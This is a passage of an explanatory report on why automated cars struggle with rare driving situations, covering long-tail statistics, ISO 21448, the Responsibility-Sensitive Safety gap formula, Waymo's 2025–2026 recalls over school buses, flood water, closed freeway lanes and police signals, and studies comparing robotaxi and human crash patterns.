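Today's fleets are large enough to meet most of the types in some long tails, so *What's Hard About Long Tails?* goes too far when it argues that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all. At half a million trips a week and an assumed five miles per trip, Waymo would cover 300 million miles in a little over two years, enough to meet 95% of the types in the more difficult world above. In Koopman's more difficult case, the same fleet would need about 2,300 years.

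Whether the right responses can all be written down therefore depends on the shape of the real tail, and Koopman's own slide about it has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A company could estimate the shape from its own records using Good–Turing estimation. It would count the types of surprise it has met exactly once, then divide by the total number of surprises to get a rough probability that the next one will be of a new type. After 10 million miles, the fleet in either imaginary world has had about 10,000 surprises. If there are 1,000 types, almost none will have occurred only once. If there are 100,000, about 9,000 will have, which gives a roughly 90% chance that the next surprise will be of a new type.

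The estimate works only if the company notices its surprises, including those that caused no harm. It also depends on how engineers sort events into types, since a child in a yellow raincoat and a man in a yellow raincoat could count as one type or two. The main hope for learning from more data is that one fix will cover many types, which would make the tail shorter than it looks. But fixes sometimes fail, and new types of event appear as the world changes.

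Driving many miles without an accident doesn't prove that a car is safe enough either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argue that society will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer. Showing that a car meets that target would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again. A car whose true rate was exactly one fatal accident per billion hours would still have about a 37% chance of finishing the test without one. The factor of 1,000 is the researchers' assumption, and a less strict target would require far fewer miles.

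### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Engineers respond to these problems partly by giving up on a complete list. The main standard for this approach is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies in a car without such faults.

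A functional insufficiency can be in a system's specification or in its performance. In an example from ISO's 2021 draft, a system can't handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. A performance insufficiency means the system isn't good enough at something it is supposed to do, such as detecting people through glass.

The standard divides possible scenarios into four areas: known safe, known hazardous, unknown hazardous and unknown safe. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, describe the aim as enlarging the known safe area by reducing known hazards and discovering as many unknown ones as possible for a given effort.

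The bus shelter case belongs in the unknown hazardous area until someone thinks of it. Engineers can then name the triggering condition that causes the error, which is people behind a glass panel at a shallow angle. They can also name the insufficiencies, which are low detection scores and an occupancy grid that treats a reflected laser pulse as having gone straight through. The standard offers several remedies. Engineers can modify the system, for instance by making the grid ignore readings from behind glass. They can restrict what the system does, perhaps by blocking any planned path into a shelter, or they can hand control to a person.

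*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the rest of the process. Before testing, engineers set a limit on the risk that may remain. They then have to show that the car stays within this limit in known scenarios and that the risk from unknown hazardous ones is low enough. After release, they check whether their estimate of this risk was accurate. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a common standard for the limit, that the remaining risk should be no greater than with a competent human driver.

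Estimating unknown hazards is more realistic than demanding a rule for every event, but the heavy tail makes the estimate very uncertain. Engineers therefore search for these hazards deliberately. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) reports that test scenarios usually start from potential insufficiencies, meaning weaknesses that somebody already suspects.

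Automated searches cover more situations. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates scene layouts and runs them in Unity, a 3D video game engine. If the simulated vehicle breaks a safety limit, the software flags the layout as a new hazard. The layouts place objects on a coarse grid and describe conditions such as clutter or a narrow passage, so the search can find dangerous arrangements that nobody had considered. It would probably miss the shelter, because its symbolic layouts contain no reflections.

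Entries in the list of known hazards can also be too broad. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested the sensor noise tolerance of a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. A single noise limit for all situations was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios. The paper recommends a separate limit for each scenario, which makes the assessment more accurate but requires a list of scenarios that is hard to complete.

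The standard itself is still changing. ISO began work on a draft of a second edition in July 2026.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another approach is to write down very few rules, but make them precise enough to prove something. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems then owned by Intel, do this in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns the duty of care into five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't assume that others will give way, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

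For the rule about the car in front, RSS has a formula for the smallest safe gap:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + ρ · a)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits, in which the front car brakes at b_max and the rear car accelerates at a until it responds, then brakes at only b_min.

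Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b_min at 4 and b_max at 8 (all chosen for illustration), the four terms are:

d = 6.7 + 0.25 + 25.9 − 11.2 ≈ 22 metres

The two-second rule would give a gap of 27 metres. If the rear car could also be guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap would shrink to about 9 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the gap would grow to about 33 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine how bad a surprise a driver has to be ready for.

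When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the rear car to respond within ρ and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof shows that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. RSS can't guarantee that other drivers won't hit the automated car, since a car boxed in on a busy motorway can't move out of the way. But if every road user followed all the rules and stayed within the assumptions, there would be no accidents.

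Koopman and colleagues found a case that the formula's original proof does not cover. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The front car can brake at only 3 m/s², while the rear car holds its speed for a one-second response time and then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero because the rear car would stop well short of where the front car stops. But the rear car closes by 1.5 metres before it starts to brake, and by another 0.9 metres before it has slowed to the front car's speed. It would hit the front car if it started less than 2.4 metres behind. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover this case.

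Their other objections are harder to fix. Braking depends on the tyres, the slope, bends in the road and ice, and a car can't determine how good the brakes are on the vehicle ahead. If engineers assume the worst everywhere, the car will keep the following distance for an icy hill even on dry, flat roads, and nobody will want to ride in it. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, each with its own proven limits. The uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly identified its region.

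*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formal proof of RSS-based control, but similarly notes that detecting on the road whether the proof applies remains an open problem.

The proof would not help at the shelter, because RSS "simply assumes that distance is known", as Koopman and colleagues put it. RSS calculates a limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby road user separately, then applies the strictest one. If perception has missed all the people, RSS sets no limit for them, and the planner can satisfy every following-distance rule while steering into the crowd.

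The rule about limited visibility might have helped, because it requires caution near places where someone could be hidden. But the car can follow that rule only if it detects that its view is limited, and the occupancy grid had recorded a 98% chance that the ground behind the glass was clear.

To handle sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object. They estimate that engineers could then check the sensing with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. If the errors are independent, two subsystems that each fail in one hour out of 32,000 would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if 1% of each subsystem's failures have a shared cause, such as a pane of glass, they would fail together about 300 times as often.

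RSS is still useful as a check on a planner that nobody fully understands. Koopman calls this arrangement a doer and a checker. The doer, a complex and possibly learned system, proposes actions, and the checker, a much simpler program, blocks any outside a safe envelope. Engineers can verify the checker by traditional methods. Koopman's diagram of how to validate each part of an automated car lists methods for the control software and the planning algorithms, but only three question marks for the parts based on machine learning.

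### Human drivers have no complete rulebook either

The obvious reply to all three arguments is that people drive without a complete list of rules. Nobody teaches a learner what to do about a branch across a double yellow line, a sofa on the motorway or a kangaroo. Koopman agrees that humans face edge cases too. He says drivers cope by extrapolating from what they know about the world, and sometimes just by sensing that something is wrong and slowing down until they work out what it is.

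A learned driving policy doesn't need a complete rulebook either. Engineers train a network on examples of driving, and it produces an action for each new scene. If enough examples show cars going around branches, bins and parked vans, the network may handle a fallen ladder correctly even though nobody has defined "obstruction".

This largely answers the first two arguments. They show that no one can write a complete set of explicit rules for driving, but people drive without one. The branch example therefore doesn't prove that automated cars can never work, because the same reasoning would rule out human drivers.

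Learning a driving policy from data doesn't solve the problem of rare events. A network produces an action even for an unfamiliar scene, with no guarantee that the action makes sense. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* describes the typical result as "arbitrary deductions and poorly-informed decisions". The paper proposes a method that accounts for the model's uncertainty when planning and requests help when the uncertainty is too great. This method can recover from some unfamiliar scenes, but not all. At the shelter, a learned policy would also receive the same weak echoes and reflections as a rule-based one.

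Doing without rules also makes testing harder. Koopman lists "no requirements" among the problems of machine learning, since engineers supply examples instead of writing down what the software must do. A tester can check that a car stopped for a particular pedestrian, but the network contains no written definition of a pedestrian to inspect, so the tester can't tell whether the car would also stop for someone in a yellow raincoat.

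## What have robotaxis misread on public roads?

No one can identify in advance every scene a trained network will get wrong, so some of its mistakes appear only in traffic. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes. One moved off while a police officer was still holding traffic. In several of these cases, the car had detected what mattered but still responded incorrectly.

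The best evidence comes from recall filings. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to describe it to the regulator, NHTSA, and explain the remedy. Recalled robotaxis seldom need to go to a garage. Waymo owns all its cars, so it sends them new software or stops using them in certain places, often before it files the report.

A car can fail to detect a signal, detect it but fail to interpret it correctly, or give something else higher priority. The filings don't always show which of these happened, and some cases involve more than one.

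| What the cars met | What they did | Likely kind of failure | Remedy and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Slowed or stopped, then drove past | Wrong priority | Software update, but incidents continued |
| Flooded road | Slowed, then drove in | Wrong priority | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| Closed freeway lanes | Drove in at speed | Failure to recognise the closure, wrong priority, or both | Software update, then new incidents and a halt to freeway rides |
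| Police slowing freeway traffic | Tried to pass | Failure to grasp meaning | Halt to freeway rides |
| Officer directing traffic | Stopped, then moved off too early | Failure to grasp that the order still applied | Software update, too recent to judge |
| School-zone speed limits (Tesla) | Allegedly drove too fast | Unknown | Regulator reviewing a petition |

### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side, and wait until the bus driver retracts the arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off.

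NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an investigation the agency opened on 17 October. The agency had learned from the news of one case in which a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus. It considered other incidents very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Austin's school district soon reported more incidents, citing 19 in a letter to Waymo, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to the company (Topka, 2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when buses pick up and drop off students. In one case, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

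Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which was filed on 10 December 2025 and covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In mid-September, the company widely deployed software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. Using those predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

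The feature had existed before without causing this behaviour, but replacing one module can expose a fault in another. As an invented example, suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 5 to passing a stop arm and 20 to blocking a priority vehicle. If the predicted chance of blocking the bus is 10%, waiting has an expected penalty of 2, so the car waits. If a new prediction method raises that chance to 60%, the expected penalty rises to 12, so the car passes the stop arm. The penalties were wrong all along, but nobody would have noticed while the predicted chance stayed below 25%.

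Waymo's engineers found the problem in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The fix gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the defect.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's record but accepted that "our behavior should be better", in a statement quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses.

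The Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the company tested its software on school buses at the district in December. The district had nevertheless counted 24 violations by mid-January, including one on 12 January. Practice with real buses would help a network that doesn't recognise stop arms, but it would do little to correct a planner with the wrong priorities or the mistake behind the 12 January violation.

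That morning, in clear weather, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. It sent a question to a remote assistant, a human who advises the car from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary account. The car responded sensibly to its uncertainty by waiting and requesting help, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

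On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy works. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025.

That may be less bad than it sounds. The faulty software had been in wide use for about nine weeks by then, while almost 51 weeks passed between the end of the installation and the query. At a constant rate per car, roughly 85% of the incidents would fall in the longer period even if the fleet hadn't grown. Waymo's fleet grew by nearly half between the recall filings of December 2025 and November 2026, so the rate per car may have dropped considerably. But a complete fix would have left no such incidents, and NHTSA is trying to find out what caused them. The query was still open in early December.

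### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes a defect in which the cars may slow for such water on higher-speed roads but not stop.

A flooded road is ambiguous because five centimetres of water can look much like fifty, yet the two depths call for different driving. Slowing down makes sense if the car uses the extra time to get a better look before deciding whether to stop. If it drives in regardless, the lower speed is a compromise that suits neither depth. Stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end crash, which might explain why the planner kept the car moving, but Waymo gives no reason in its filing.

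Waymo responded the same day by shrinking the cars' operational design domain. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was an interim measure, and the company was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. NHTSA replied that the filing did not include a remedy and that Waymo would have to amend it.

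The first limits apparently weren't enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Weather-based restrictions also depend on someone knowing where the water will be, and a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day.

### Closed freeway lanes

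Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some improvements. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered an active construction zone.

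In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the cars in the Phoenix cases did not recognise the closure signs. It does not say whether they missed the signs or detected them and misunderstood them. Waymo says that in the Bay Area cases the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

As an example of the first cause, suppose a lorry ahead brakes sharply and the planner searches for a way around it. A lane behind cones is often the emptiest part of the road, so on a map of free space it looks like a good way out, and the gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car. A driver knows that a row of cones means the whole lane is closed, but a system that treats each cone as a separate obstacle would detect only small objects with space between them.

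In May, Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo through a freeway construction zone. He told CBS News that the car "sped up" with signs, lights and police in the distance. It eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. Slade was frightened and may have misjudged the speed, but Waymo's filing also describes cars driving "at speed" in construction zones.

Waymo halted freeway rides on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Its software update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever the software detected that it might be in one. The last change is promising because the car can slow down before the software is certain. Waymo also made more remote assistance available in these zones. It began restoring freeway rides on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by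 29 June.

By October, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such events between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day Waymo limited where its cars could drive to keep them away from closed lanes, but on 9 November three more entered a coned-off work area, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the later recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

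California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesman told KQED that the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that had followed the incursions of 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). It continued to test on freeways with trained people behind the wheel.

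Waymo stressed that the incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes the company calling them "largely isolated incidents". They were rare relative to all Waymo trips, at about one per 260,000 (11 events in 40 days, at half a million trips a week), although the rate on freeways alone must be higher.

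These mistakes were clustered rather than isolated. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. Two Waymos had already hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix. Three cars in a row endanger a construction crew much more than one car on each of three different nights.

On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over robotaxis driving into closed freeway lanes, this time covering 4,488 vehicles. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a spokesperson who called this recall and another filed the same day "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". On 30 November the company still had no software remedy, and the only protection was keeping the cars off freeways. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road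 hazards before it lifts the ban.

### Police officers and emergency scenes

The California order also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while a crew removes debris. A Waymo tried to get past, briefly driving on the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

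In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says his first traffic break confused him. He had never heard of the manoeuvre, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because it was weaving with its lights on, which clearly meant that drivers shouldn't overtake. Waymo's software had probably detected the patrol car, since the Waymo steered around it, but the software seems not to have recognised the weaving as a signal to stay behind. No detailed technical explanation is public.

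The second recall of 19 November concerns a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) and from Tiền Phong. Waymo says it knows of no other crash caused by the defect.

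Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces what is probably Waymo's report of the same crash. It describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped where police were directing traffic, then entered the junction after cross traffic cleared and hit a passenger car at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury.

An order to stop remains in force when a lorry passes between the officer and the car. The software detected the signal and obeyed it, but did not retain it properly once the officer was out of view. Uber's test car in Tempe had a related fault, discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Keeping information too long can also cause errors, as with the Cruise robotaxi that relied on an outdated assumption about the hidden half of a bus. A planner therefore has to distinguish information that can go out of date, such as the speed of a hidden vehicle, from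 information that stays valid, such as an officer's order that no one has lifted.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies reports that the first updates came in mid-September and that the filing was late partly because Waymo and NHTSA were discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

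By then NHTSA had been pressing the whole industry on this for months. In a letter dated 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter does not include company names or the number of incidents.

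A Waymo drove through the middle of a police standoff, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026). The article also mentions reports that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive. Such a change could make a planner more likely to go when it should wait, but Waymo's recall filings don't give it as a cause.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote in the letter, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency, the term used in ISO 21448.

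He is right that a large fleet meets these scenes often. Even if only one trip in 5,000 passed an emergency scene (an invented figure), Waymo's cars would pass 100 a week. Fires and police cordons could still be edge cases in Koopman's sense if they are scarce in the training data. That would help explain the failures but not excuse them, because a company that knows its data lack emergency scenes can collect or stage more.

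Morrison planned to meet the developers by the end of July. He also told Bloomberg News that his agency was working on rules for how automated cars must behave (*NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026). The agency intends to define "behavioral competencies", with a test for each, and to finish before President Trump's current term ends. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a car passes.

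That goal fits some situations better than others. A test track can easily reproduce a school bus with its stop arm out. The traffic break would be harder to turn into a pass-or-fail test, because the test should show how a car responds when police do something new to it, and developers can train for any manoeuvre in a published test. The attempt to pass the highway patrol came four months after the letter.

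### Tesla and school zones

There is much less public information about Tesla's robotaxis, and the most relevant case is so far only an allegation. According to AutoSpies, NHTSA confirmed in October 2026 that it was reviewing claims that 2026 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in school zones with their automated system engaged. The claims come from a petition that includes one complaint to the agency, three social media reports and links to three videos. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

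Even if the videos are genuine, speeding alone wouldn't reveal the cause. Many school-zone limits apply only at certain hours or while a light is flashing. A car could miss the sign, read it correctly but wrongly conclude the limit isn't in force, or exceed the limit to keep up with other traffic. Each fault would need a different fix.

### Gaps in the record

Nearly all these cases involve Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the United States, which has far more chances to make mistakes in public. A company with 20 cars might handle school buses much worse and never appear in the news, so these cases don't show that Waymo's cars have the worst judgement. Waymo was involved in 536 (94%) of the 572 crashes involving automated vehicles that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). That count isn't adjusted for miles driven and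 doesn't indicate who was at fault.

Some mistakes are also much easier to catch than others. The bus that the Waymo passed on 12 January had cameras to film vehicles that ignore its stop arms, and Austin's school district compiled the incidents and sent them to the regulator. A district without such cameras might not know of any incidents. The Austin figures therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars behaved worse there than in Phoenix or Atlanta.

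The filings also don't include the number of times the cars handled closed lanes correctly. Eleven incursions would be alarming if the cars had met 100 closed lanes that autumn, but much less so if they had met 100,000. Waymo could work this out from its own logs, but it doesn't have to publish the figure in its recall reports. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update had no effect or prevented nine out of ten incursions.

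The causes are also hard to check, because the explanations come from the company that built the software. The recall form has a separate field for the cause of a defect, but Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, flood water and the spring construction zones. The only explanation in each filing is a few lines in the description of the defect. The "and/or" in the construction filing leaves open whether the cars needed better perception, better priorities or both.

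US filings also don't cover robotaxis in Chinese cities, so they can't show whether cars developed for roads with different signs and police signals make the same mistakes.

The largest gap in these cases concerns perception failures, because some don't change how the car drives. Police notice a car in a closed lane, and a passenger notices when the car drives towards construction lights. But if a robotaxi mistook a crowded bus shelter for empty ground and drove past, it would take the same path as if it had detected everyone inside. The error would become visible only if the car had a reason to swerve. The shortage of clear perception failures in these cases is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

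Crash statistics would also omit these incidents. None of the 11 closed-lane events in the autumn involved a collision, and Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus defect.

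## Do human drivers judge unclear scenes better?

People seem to be much better than automated cars at drawing conclusions from context, but they are also often distracted, tired or drunk. Waymo's cars crash far less per mile than human drivers on the city streets where researchers have compared the two. However, crash rates can't show who judges unclear scenes better, because most judgements, good or bad, never lead to a crash.

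### Suspecting a crowd behind the glass

A driver who approaches the shelter at half past eight on a weekday doesn't need a clear view to suspect that people are waiting there, because it is rush hour and a bus is slowing down for the stop. A detector registers the people only if they themselves score above its cut-off, and the reflections in the glass keep their scores below it.

The driver's guess can be written as odds, with invented figures. Suppose half the shelters on this route are occupied at this hour, which gives odds of 1. Suppose also that a bus is three times as likely to slow for an occupied stop as for an empty one. The driver then glances at the glass and sees nobody. That is weak evidence, because an empty shelter always looks empty and the glare makes an occupied one look empty 80% of the time:

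odds = 1 × 3 × 0.8 = 2.4

probability = 2.4 / 3.4 ≈ 0.71

A driver is less exact, but knows that glare hides things and so doesn't rely much on a pane of glass looking empty. The occupancy grid in the earlier example counted each reading through the glass as new evidence that the ground was clear.

Engineers could add background knowledge to the software, such as where people tend to stand. A network may also learn some of this on its own, since people in photographs often stand at bus stops. But it may also wrongly learn that yellow things are signs, as Koopman's team apparently found with people in yellow clothing.

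Koopman's two stop signs take even more context to tell apart. One is on a fixed pole with a pedestrian's hand resting on it, and a road worker is holding the other. Koopman lists several possible clues. The worker should be wearing high-visibility clothing, and a construction zone may be in sight, though it could be around a corner. The worker's pole may be resting on the road surface, and it may not be the type used for permanent signs. A detailed map would help if it were correct, but some cars don't have one for every area. None of these clues is reliable alone, yet most drivers would recognise the worker at a glance.

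Koopman attributes the difference to common sense, which he thinks machine learning lacks and at best imitates unevenly. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, argues similarly in The Conversation that people in a new situation use judgement and don't simply repeat what they did in the most similar one they remember. A self-driving car, he says, has to guess or stop. These are expert opinions, not measurements, but Brown has also studied how the cars behave in traffic.

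### Seventy videos of self-driving cars

In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. According to the University of Copenhagen, they examined individual sequences in depth rather than surveying more broadly. The study won a best paper award at a 2023 conference on human–computer interaction.

Brown explains in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that people drive slowly or quickly partly to show what they intend. According to his earlier article for the university, they can combine such movements to make and accept offers, show urgency or ask for something. For example, a driver who slows down well before a narrow gap is usually offering it to the oncoming car. An automated car might slow at the same place because of an uncertain detection. The oncoming driver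 would take that as an offer too, and both cars might then enter the gap.

A family and a driverless car had trouble interpreting each other when the parents waved the car on. The car apparently didn't understand the wave and stood still, which looked like a signal for the family to cross. Its position and speed were easy to measure, but the family couldn't tell what it would do next.

In the researchers' recordings, the cars most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping in the road, sometimes in quite ordinary circumstances. Brown points out that stopping can itself create a hazard, for example in front of a fire engine.

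The videos can't show how often any of this happens, because people choose what to upload, and a car that stops for no apparent reason makes a more interesting video than one that drives normally. The researchers could see that a car had stopped, but not whether it had missed an object, made a bad forecast or was waiting for a remote assistant. The cars' software is also at least three years old now. Still, close study of video can reveal misunderstandings that crash records leave out because everyone avoided a collision.

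### Looking without seeing

Good judgement helps only when the driver is paying attention. At 30 mph, a car travels 27 metres during a two-second glance at a phone, slightly more than the 26 metres it needs to stop on a dry road. The Uber operator in Tempe was distracted by a phone. Alcohol and tiredness slow a driver's reactions, and at 30 mph an extra half second adds almost 7 metres to the stopping distance.

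People can also look directly at something and fail to notice it. A driver waiting at a junction may check the road for cars, see none, and pull out in front of a motorcycle in full view. Road-safety researchers call this a "looked but failed to see" error. Expectation is part of the cause. It helps a driver suspect that there are hidden people at a shelter, but it can also make a driver miss people who are visible. For example, someone who has passed an empty shelter every Sunday for a year may not notice if it is full one Sunday.

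People don't always interpret unclear scenes correctly, even when they are alert. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus after a human remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

Waymo, citing NHTSA data, lists speeding, impaired and distracted driving, and passengers not wearing seat belts as the top causes of fatal collisions. None of these involves misinterpreting an odd scene. Without a drunk, tired or distracted driver, a robotaxi could therefore crash much less often than the average human-driven car, even if it were worse at judging such scenes.

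### Crashes at dusk and on turns

In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding tried to compare automated and human driving under similar conditions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises their study, which matched 2,100 crashes involving automated or driver-assisted cars with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. Crashes were less likely with automation in most of the matched situations, but they were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent during turns.

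Those two figures are consistent with a perception system that works less well in poor light and a planner that misjudges other drivers, but they are weak evidence for either. The study included driver-assistance systems, which have a person in charge, so the results don't describe robotaxis alone. The crash records also differed. Human drivers' crashes came from California's crash database, whereas operators of automated cars had to report contacts too minor for most people to report to the police.

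Comparisons that use crash data without mileage also can't account for how much each group drives in different conditions. Suppose robotaxis did 15% of their driving at dawn and dusk and other cars did 5%. Even if both were equally safe, the share of crashes at those hours would be three times as large for robotaxis.

Given that limit, Jang's own study examines only whether automated cars have a different mix of crashes. Jang used a language model to sort operators' written accounts into the crash types that the US government uses for human drivers. The comparison covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, including 576 that were driverless under the broader of two definitions. To account for minor contacts, Jang repeated the comparison with several rules for which incidents were serious enough to count.

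Under every rule, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for single-vehicle crashes. The first result appears to contradict the 2024 finding, but Jang considers the two studies too different to compare directly. The language model's classifications also matched the official crash-type coding only 74% of the time, and that coding can't be used to check its classification of turn-across-path crashes. Jang's checks make it unlikely that classification errors explain the turn-across-path result, but they don't rule this out in every version of the comparison. The study is a single-author preprint, and 79% of the driverless incidents came from Waymo.

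In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the automated vehicle was stationary at the moment of impact 42% of the time, compared with 5% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. We can't tell from these percentages whether a stationary car had stopped in good time for somebody else's mistake or had halted in an awkward place, as in Brown's videos.

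### Crash rates per mile

Researchers need to know how far automated cars drive to tell whether the cars crash less often than human drivers, and Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for this. Its researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and 11 types of crash. The biggest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

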